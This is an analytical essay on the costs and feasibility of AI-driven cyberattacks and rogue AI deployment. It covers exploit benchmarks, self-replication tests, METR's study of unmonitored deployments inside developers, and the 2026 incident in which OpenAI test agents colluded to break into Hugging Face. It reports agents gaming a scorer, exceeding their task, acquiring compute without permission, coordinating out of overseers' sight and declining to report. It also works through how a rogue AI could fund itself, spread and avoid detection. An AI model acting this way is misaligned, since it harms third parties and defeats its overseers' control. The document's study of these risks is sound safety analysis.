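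*CyberChainBench* (2026) tested AI agents on contracts with real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek V4 made a simulated profit of $44.7 million and cost 37 cents per contract it tried to exploit. The table treats each model's exploit score as its success rate. The last column adds the invented assumptions that only one contract in a thousand has a usable flaw and that checking a sound contract costs as much as attacking a flawed one.

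| Model | Cost per contract | Exploit score | Cost per success in the test | Cost per success if one contract in 1,000 is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.37 | 36.6% | $1.01 | About $1,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.45 | 42.3% | $10.50 | About $10,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 | 20.2% | $74 | About $74,000 |

Testing a model only on flawed contracts can be misleading, as the last column shows. A thief who had to search for victims would face the same low density of victims that Herley described. At $1,000 per success, he could still profit from many small contracts, but at $74,000 he would need much richer ones. Paying more also doesn't guarantee better work, since Gemini cost 40 times as much per contract as DeepSeek and scored lower.

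Anthropic has its own benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the evidence by an AI research organisation, reports that Mythos Preview got a perfect score on it. The scoring allows eight attempts at each contract and counts a success if any attempt works, so a success could cost up to eight times as much as a single attempt. Old thefts also have public explanations, which a model may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues moved to undiscovered flaws partly because it's hard to tell whether a model found a known flaw through skill or memory.

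For a misaligned AI, robbing smart contracts would mostly be a way to raise money. The low prices in the table are therefore more relevant to its budget limit than to its chance of a decisive success.

### Cheaper tokens, longer attempts

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* reports that by 2025 a small OpenAI model identified private information more precisely than the original GPT-4 had at launch, for a hundredth of the price. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 60% less per success than GPT-6 Astra.

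Open-weight models spread these abilities further. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, but in December 2026 Haigh put the gap at 4 to 6 months. He expects open models to match the hacking abilities of the Astra models during 2027. Anyone with enough computers could then run such a model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer couldn't withdraw it.

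But attackers may also need to buy more tokens. In AISI's work on longer runs, each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take about 660 million tokens, or 13 times as many as reaching 30%. The price of a token would have to fall by a factor of 13 for the longer run to cost the same as the 50-million-token run.

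An attacker could make many short runs instead. In the same illustration, if every run uses its full allowance, short runs take an average of 40 million tokens per success and long ones take 167 million. Short runs therefore seem more efficient, at least for tasks they can complete at all. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

The risk of detection can make long runs the better choice. If each run has a 1% chance of a detection that ends the campaign, an attacker using short runs eventually succeeds 83% of the time, and one using long runs 97% of the time. An AI with plenty of computing power and a strong need to avoid detection should therefore use long runs. An AI with less computing power might have to use short runs and accept the greater risk of detection.

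### Defenders can buy the same labour

The main reply to the premise of cheap labour is that defenders can buy it too. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers can fix flaws before releasing software. They point out that people had similar worries about fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to find what breaks it. Attackers did use fuzzers, but the tools became an essential part of defence.

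Anthropic gave selected companies and software projects early access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own code. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed, and found that the number was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. One of the companies, Palo Alto Networks, said AI models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

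Epoch AI is careful about how much of the increase to credit to the new model, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits and a surge in spending could explain much of it. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This modest result is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that repeated searching can leave little for the next attacker to find.

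In a two-week defensive project, AISI staff used several AI models to search a test copy of their own research platform for security flaws. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. But the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited picture of how useful the models will be in practice.

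In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig's view that securing a system now means spending more tokens on finding exploits than attackers will. Security is only partly a contest of spending, because one fix protects a program against every attacker and a developer can search its code before anyone else sees it, though an attacker only has to find a flaw that the defenders missed.

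Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws and the defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one. They will find 18 on average, but their chance of finding all 20 is only 12%. If their chance of finding each flaw is 99%, their chance of finding all 20 rises to 82%. These figures treat the flaws as equally hard to find. In practice, defenders and attackers using similar models would probably miss many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders.

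### Patches that come too late

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix. By April 2026, cheap AI labour had shifted the shortage from people who find flaws to people who check and repair them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results that month, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic was paying human experts to check reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming the maintainers, many of whom look after free software.

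In a critical briefing, the security blog flyingpenguin (2026) wrote that by June there were 23,019 reported vulnerabilities and Anthropic had shown 75 fixes. The blog argued from this gap that Anthropic was exaggerating, since people had checked only 8% of the findings. That would make AI labour less productive than Anthropic claims. If Anthropic is right, however, thousands of serious flaws were waiting for repairs.

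AI could eventually do more of the repair work, but writing a good patch can be harder than finding the flaw. In *CyberChainBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost nearly $22 for each contract it tried to patch and scored 1.1%. Claude models and OpenAI's Codex models did better, though spending more improved their scores only slightly.

A patch can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues say a skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to turn this information into an exploit, and Mythos Preview has done it in less than a day. At that speed, a company that installs updates once a month could be exposed for about four weeks. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, and to take systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them.

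Slow patching helps thieves, who can choose any victim that hasn't patched yet, more than it helps a misaligned AI that has to get into its developer's servers. A rich developer can afford to search its own code for flaws and install updates quickly. But the developer also depends on software that other people maintain, and the AI could run copies of itself on badly protected computers elsewhere.

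## Tests of whether a rogue AI could get money and compute

An AI has to run on somebody's computers, however cheap its attack becomes. If it runs unnoticed inside the company that developed it, it doesn't have to pay for chips or electricity, though the company's bills and logs record what it uses. Outside the company, it would have to earn or steal money to rent computers, break into other people's computers, or find someone willing to supply computers.

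### The price of 10,000 copies

Suppose one copy of an AI writes 100 tokens a second without stopping. It produces 8.64 million tokens a day, which cost about $86 at $10 per million. Running 10,000 copies costs about $864,000 a day, or $315 million a year. A rogue AI with $100,000 could run a single copy for just over three years, or 10,000 copies for less than three hours.

Prices in 2026 were both above and below that $10. LLM Stats' *Vending-Bench 2*, a web page that ranks models, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and a Google model at 50 cents and $3. For writing alone, a copy would cost $216 a day on the Claude model and $26 on the Google one. Reading files and its own earlier work would add to the bill. The Decoder, a news site, reports that one AI worked for 19 days without human help to recreate a computer program, which cost $2,600,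 or about $137 a day.

Renting chips directly is cheaper than paying these prices, at least for a small model, because the prices have to help cover a developer's research as well as its chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. One A100 is enough to run the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, and it can run several copies at once. If ten copies could share a chip without slowing down, 10,000 copies would need 1,000 chips and cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. But a model of that size is much weaker than the best models, which may need far more hardware.

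These sums matter little to an AI that is only trying to break into one network. GPT-6.2 Astra needed $168 for AISI's hardest simulated network, which is about what it costs to run one copy for two days. At that price, $5,000 would buy about 30 such attacks. The costs are large when an AI needs thousands of copies for months, as it might if people had noticed it and begun to fight back.

### Agents in business

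There is little evidence that an AI could pay such bills honestly. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from a careers charity, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made $0 in four runs. It would have had to earn about $346 per run to cover its own cost of $86 a day. But four days is very little time to start a business, and many people would also have earned nothing.

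Andon Labs, a company that puts AIs in charge of shops to find out what they can do, runs longer tests. In Vending-Bench 2, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and must handle difficult suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 led LLM Stats' ranking, finishing the year with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

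$8,000 over the year is about $22 a day, which would pay for the model to generate text for six hours at 100 tokens a second. Running a vending machine probably takes less time than that, so the model could cover its own costs but would have little left for anything else.

In a later version of the test, several models ran competing simulated vending machines and could email each other under false names. Claude Opus 5 did best, finishing with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. This is a small reason to doubt that rogue AIs with different goals would keep their agreements.

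Real shops have been harder for AIs to run. Andon Labs gave an AI called Luna $100,000 and a credit card to run a shop in San Francisco, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Rent alone is $7,500 a month, which would use up the money in about 13 months without sales. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI in charge ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

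An AI-run café in Stockholm had similar trouble. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the AI's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

A rogue AI would be more likely to look for work it could do online, such as currency trading, where it wouldn't need to pay rent. In a live trading experiment by the University of Hong Kong, models' results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Alibaba's Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. On $100,000, that gain would pay for about 115 days of one copy's work, though a profit in one experiment could easily be luck. The loss would equal the cost of 175 days of work.

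Theft looks more promising. DeepSeek V4 took $44.7 million in simulated thefts from smart contracts, enough to run 10,000 copies for about 52 days. A real thief would first have to find contracts with flaws, and its victims would have a reason to look for it.

### Copies on other people's computers

An AI could avoid renting computers by taking over other people's. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Anthropic and OpenAI had already included replication in their safety rules, but both later gave it less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated the ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its safety thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research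 category, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

Meanwhile, models became much better at the skills involved. AISI's RepliBench tests each skill separately, with tasks such as passing the identity checks for financial services or buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

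The best models were good at getting money and compute in these tests, and worse at copying themselves onto a computer and staying there. RepliBench uses simplified tasks and doesn't require a model to make a profit, so these results don't necessarily conflict with Claude Opus 4.7's failure to earn a dollar. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world. The model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

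Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence by telling an agent to break into a server, take its password and install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the server in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, left one in 29 of the 36 runs in which it agreed to try. GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of 36 runs and refused in another 46. Even the oldest Claude model could already do the hacking, so most of the improvement in the Claude models came from getting better at moving and starting a large model.

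The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. A rogue AI that also lacked this access could get more labour the same way, but the new model might not share its goals, so the AI would face some of the same problems of trust as a human employer.

Qwen3.6-27B left a working copy of itself in a third of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine and started another copy there, without human help.

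The researchers had made this easy by giving the agent the address of each server and ensuring that each had a simple flaw, no extra defences, a password the agent could obtain and chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck in the real world is probably finding servers that have suitable chips and that the agent can break into. AISI's later tests suggest that better models could get past stronger defences, but that wouldn't make servers with suitable chips more common.

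How fast copies could spread depends heavily on that search. Let b be the number of new copies that each copy makes in a day, and s the rate at which defenders shut copies down. Starting from one copy, the average number after t days is

e^((b − s)t)

In the tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made another each hour and nobody intervened, there would be more than 10,000 copies after 14 hours. If instead only one exposed server in 10,000 were suitable and each copy could check 1,000 servers a day, each copy would make an average of 0.1 new copies a day (b = 0.1), and the average number of copies would reach 10,000 after about 92 days.

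Defenders would also shut down copies. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for businesses to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed half of all copies within ten days, the daily removal rate s would be about 0.07. The average number of copies would then take about 300 days to reach 10,000, and 69% of outbreaks that began with a single copy would eventually die out. If the copies found servers half as fast, the average number would shrink.

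The search figures are invented, and the formula treats each discovery as independent. Finding one copy would help defenders recognise others, though the copies could also learn, and might move on before anyone investigated. But the calculation shows why a chain of four machines is weak evidence of how far an AI could spread. Depending on its supply of targets, an AI could outpace defenders within a day or might never become numerous.

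When a rogue AI runs on someone else's hardware, the owner loses the use of expensive chips and pays for the electricity. Copying the larger Qwen model means moving about 119 gigabytes of data. Air and colleagues list such transfers and unusual chip use among the signs defenders could look for, although ordinary AI work produces many of the same signs.

### Inside the developer

An AI working inside the company that developed it starts out among computers that can already run it. METR studied this case in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment, and how well the deployment would have withstood the company's attempts to find it and shut it down.

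Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning these models write before answering, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could withhold confidential details or leave the study without any public announcement. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor especially relevant. The study is therefore less independent than an official inspection, but METR had much better access than most outside researchers get.

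In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR looked at means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's behaviour.

80,000 Hours reports that in one test, Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling 16 effective plans for defeating the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones. This may be because an agent trying to hide may discover its mistakes only by getting caught, whereas mistakes in software show up quickly.

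The evidence on motive was mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when METR made the task hard enough. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR found that agents were mostly trying to finish a task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

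That motive can still lead an agent to look for more compute. 80,000 Hours describes how Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to use another model through an account that had run out of credit, searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. An agent that seeks extra compute only for its current task is quite unlike the patient AI in the one-success argument, and it might stop looking for compute once the task was over. But its behaviour shows that an AI can start acquiring resources without permission even if it isn't trying to take over the world.

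To test what opportunities a misaligned AI would have, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one. He found that a small unmonitored deployment was possible, enough to run about one copy of a leading model, and he defeated parts of the monitoring with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes. Developers can read something similar from current models, which rely on written reasoning for hard tasks.

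METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but couldn't have made them very robust. They couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running despite a determined effort to shut it down. A rogue agent would leave traces in billing records, cloud logs and network monitoring, and these would all have to fit its story if anyone grew suspicious.

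Rein expected that if an AI tried to do anything significant, Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most. Other companies may be slower. OpenAI's agents operated for two months before attacking Hugging Face, without anyone realising what they were doing, and gained access to a computer cluster inside OpenAI, according to The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

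Larger deployments are easier to see. At the assumed price, one unauthorised copy adds $86 a day to the developer's costs, which would be very hard to spot in the total, while ten thousand copies add $864,000 a day. But growing use of AI inside these companies could make even a large deployment less conspicuous. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months.

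Leaving its developer's computers would be another obstacle for a rogue AI. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to a model's weights. An agent could therefore control some of its developer's computers and still be unable to copy itself elsewhere.

METR tentatively planned a similar study for late 2026, but doesn't seem to have published one by December. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research carried out in summer 2026. That review covered only one company, so it can't show whether the conclusion about all four still holds.

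### What a decisive success would need

A small deployment might last long enough for the AI to steal data or damage some research, but people could still stop it afterwards. To succeed decisively, the AI would probably need hardware they couldn't switch off, people or machines to act for it, and enough time to get both.

Hardware limits may weaken quickly. The number of computers that could host a rogue AI is growing as smaller models become more capable and more companies install suitable chips. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months of its study. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's later investigation of Anthropic found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Agents' failure to make a deployment robust in March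 is therefore weak evidence about what they could do a year later.

A rogue AI could find human help easier to get than it seems. Fortune (2026) reports that when one of Andon Labs' cafés needed a barista, the AI in charge advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. But this AI was acting for a real company, with people who could sign a lease and take responsibility for the staff. A rogue AI would need someone to provide a legal front, or have to pretend to be a person or a company. It would also need money to pay people in advance.

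The shops still employ people for physical work that the AI can't do. How much this matters to a takeover depends on the plan. An AI that tried to control people by threatening their computer networks might need little physical help, but one that meant to do without people would have to keep power stations running and replace broken chips, and writing software quickly would help with only part of that work.

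The longer an AI spends getting resources, and the more ways it uses to get them, the more chances people have to notice. Renting computers leaves payment records, stealing money creates victims, hacking leaves traces on networks, and people hired to help may talk. Suppose each of these four activities has a 1% chance a day of exposing the whole operation. An AI that does only one of them has a 74% chance of staying hidden for 30 days, compared with 30% for an AI that does all four.

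Gathering more resources may not be worth the risk of exposure. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of decisive success if it acts now, but could raise that to 20% by gathering resources for 90 days. Waiting is better only if the daily chance of exposure is below about 3.3%. If the AI carries out one of the four activities, it has about an 8% chance of staying hidden and succeeding. If it carries out all four, the chance falls to about 0.5%, which is worse than the 1% it would have had by acting immediately.

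A misaligned AI might avoid most of this risk by staying in its authorised job. Developers willingly pay to run many copies of their most useful models, so the AI could work on a large scale without earning money or hijacking computers. It would have to do its assigned work under whatever monitoring its developer used, and it couldn't openly direct the other copies. But if it could wait, doing that work well might be its safest way to get more computing power, because its developer would have a reason to keep supplying it.

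## What AI agents did in the 2026 security incidents

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents didn't pay for their computing power and weren't trying to make money, so their behaviour is evidence of how attackers act when they don't need to make a profit.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specific software flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

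Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Attackers who wanted a test score

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into using the flaw the agent is told to use. Agents with these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the message board.

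An agent with an impossible task would fail if it worked honestly, so a failed attempt to cheat would leave it no worse off. This means that C equaled F in the threshold for a single attempt. OpenAI had already given each agent a budget for its run, so k was close to zero. An attacker in this position has a reason to try almost anything, even if success earns it only a passing score.

Hugging Face and the investigators disagree about why the agents attacked it. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions, while the investigators could also read the agents' reasoning.

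Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 wanted both. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for the analysis, and they acknowledge they can't rule out that it misled them.

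The list of motives doesn't include money or control over humans. But 66 of the 100 agents had a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or login credentials. This fits Omohundro's argument that agents with almost any goal, in this case a test score, will tend to gather resources.

### Using the agents with the least to lose

The agents pooled their work. When one found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds more started using it or looking for deeper access. The whole group could use a discovery that a lone human hacker might have sold or kept secret.

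The agents also divided up the risks. One agent with a large budget coordinated much of the effort to deceive the scorer. It appointed other agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. The recruiters also pressed agents that had improperly seen the answers to their tasks, since these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

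It makes economic sense for an agent to give up some of its own chance of passing to run an experiment that helps other agents, if the agents value each other's success. Suppose, with invented figures, that an experiment has a 20% chance of working and would then raise 300 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each. On average, it produces 0.6 extra passes. If the agent running it gives up a 5% chance of passing its own task, the group gains 0.55 passes on average, but if it gives up a 70% chance, the group loses 0.1.

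Some agents needed persuading. One promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent then seems to have run the experiment. An agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated for the same reason, then decided that its own prospects were probably near zero.

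Another agent abandoned its experiment after estimating that the result would matter in fewer than 5% of cases, while the risk to its own task might be more than 20%. So at least some agents weighed risks against benefits, even though no money was involved.

Early in the campaign, one agent urged another to try an experiment that might crash it permanently. The second agent tried it and never reported back, and within about ten minutes others were warning the group not to repeat it. In the p/(p + d) model, this counts as a harmless failure, because the campaign continued and the remaining agents had learned something.

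The agents also passed on their work. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newer agent became the coordinator.

The agents cooperated, but far from perfectly. They duplicated each other's work and sometimes overwrote shared files. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. Nearly all of the agents ran on the same model and had much the same goal, and one researcher noted that their training had taught them to collaborate in some situations. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence that AIs with different goals would cooperate.

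### Why nobody reported the attack

Carlsmith suggested that a conspiracy of AIs might fail because one of them would report it. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1% chance of telling someone, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been about one in 170,000. The agents were clearly not independent. If a model doesn't report misconduct, its copies probably won't either, so running more of them adds little protection. Some agents also saw no easy way to reach a human, and giving them one might have helped.

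Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's computers, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. More often, the agents' doubts had little effect on what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

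The agents were careful about damage. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who noticed that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they asked for it to be simulated rather than run. This looks like what Carlsmith calls inhibition, though it may only have been caution. Either way, it limited the harm they did but didn't stop them from breaking in.

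### An attack they didn't need

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They could have submitted those answers and got a perfect score, but they did not because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way.

The belief was reasonable, since their instructions said that other methods would fail and a published paper on ExploitGym seemed to describe such a check. But as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI wasn't using one. The agents broke into Hugging Face about two days later to learn how to defeat the check they expected.

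This imagined check deterred the agents from the easy way of cheating, so they turned to more elaborate methods that did more harm to other people. Terrorists responded in a similar way when airports installed metal detectors, by switching to other methods. A safeguard that blocks one form of misconduct can therefore make another more attractive, even if the attacker only imagines the safeguard.

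Many of the agents also had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and hoped to find something useful. A thief who had to pay 700 people for several days would want a better reason, but a vague hope was enough for agents whose runs were already paid for.

The agents seem to have gained very little from the attack. According to the summary in Schneier's post, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared connected to ExploitGym and a similar test. The coordinating agent had hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be involved in running its task, and it lost interest when others found no sign of this.

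The models of attacking and cooperating use an attacker's actual chance of success, but an attacker decides based on its own estimate. An AI that overestimated its chances could attempt a takeover that was almost certain to fail. That might give people a warning, though a failed attempt can still do a lot of harm, as Aum Shinrikyo's did.

### How people noticed and stopped it

Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the agents' preparations on other computers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on Saturday the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th.

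Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini, so the agents survived at least 8,800 failures before they lost access. If any action could have prompted the response that shut them out, the chance that a given action would do so was roughly one in 17,600. This is a crude estimate from a single attack, and the actions were small steps in a break-in rather than attempts at a decisive success. But it suggests that d can be tiny for each step when an attacker is fast and the defenders react slowly.

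Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with connecting the signals that revealed the break-in. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had raised alerts, but the company didn't treat them as urgent enough or connect them during the attack. Its security team cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

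By then the attack had lost most of its strength. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but they don't know why. Some of the remaining agents didn't realise that anyone had shut them out. One guessed that a service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

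OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. According to its incident report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents taking the same test and using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop them. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the internal service they were using. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and started a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents had set up a new message board by the next day.

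OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity behind the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection after it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials. It learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the break-in it had announced four days earlier.

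Detection therefore protects people only if staff understand what they have found and act on it. If staff noticed 90% of campaigns, recognised half of those as dangerous and stopped 80% of the ones they recognised, they would stop only 36% of all campaigns. Perfect monitoring would raise that to 40%, while recognising every campaign they noticed would raise it to 72%.

The July attack is consistent with METR's conclusion that a rogue deployment couldn't survive a determined effort to shut it down, since the agents lost their access once Hugging Face acted. But OpenAI took three weeks after its first alert in June to discover that its agents were responsible.

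### Who paid for it

OpenAI paid for the computing power on both sides of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits for AI models, which OpenAI gave them for free. They took no payment for the work. The estimate excludes wages, OpenAI's own inquiry and Hugging Face's repairs.

The attack may have cost much less. If 700 agents had each used five million tokens at $10 per million, their computing would have cost $35,000. Each would have had to use about 57 million tokens for the total to reach $400,000. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, but the investigators don't give an average, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that understanding what a large group of agents has done can cost at least as much as the attack.

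Cheap AI labour helped Hugging Face too. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. It first tried Anthropic's Claude models, but their safeguards treated much of the work as hacking and blocked it, so the company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. Defenders may be able to buy the same AI labour as attackers, but they need to check beforehand that safeguards won't block their work.

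Hugging Face also faced the cost of preparing for the next attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. That was 250 times what the investigators spent, though it was a request for help rather than an estimate of the damage.

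The agents themselves bore almost none of these costs. Some lost their chance of passing the test, and OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep running would have considered deactivation a severe penalty. The investigators list no motive related to the model's survival, so the attack is weak evidence of how much the risk of deactivation would deter an AI that wanted to survive.

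### Incidents in other tests

Models from companies other than OpenAI also attacked real targets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed similar incidents within weeks. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set up some of its tests wrongly, and that the incidents went back to April. The developer again paid for the tests its models were taking, and the break-ins affected three outside organisations.

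AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about one for every six runs. The count doesn't measure how serious the actions were. But several organisations have reported such behaviour, so it would be hard to blame the Hugging Face attack on one company's unusual model.

### How serious a warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, regards the attack as a major warning, and the report she co-wrote contains good reasons for this view. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined it, many knowing it was outside their task. Nobody had designed the research model to behave badly or trained it to obey every request.

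Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Security researcher Nathan Hamiel is more cautious in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026), written about a month before the investigators published their findings. He accepts that AI is making real advances in hacking, but argues for keeping the attack in perspective because the world is complex and expectations about such advances often turn out to be wrong.

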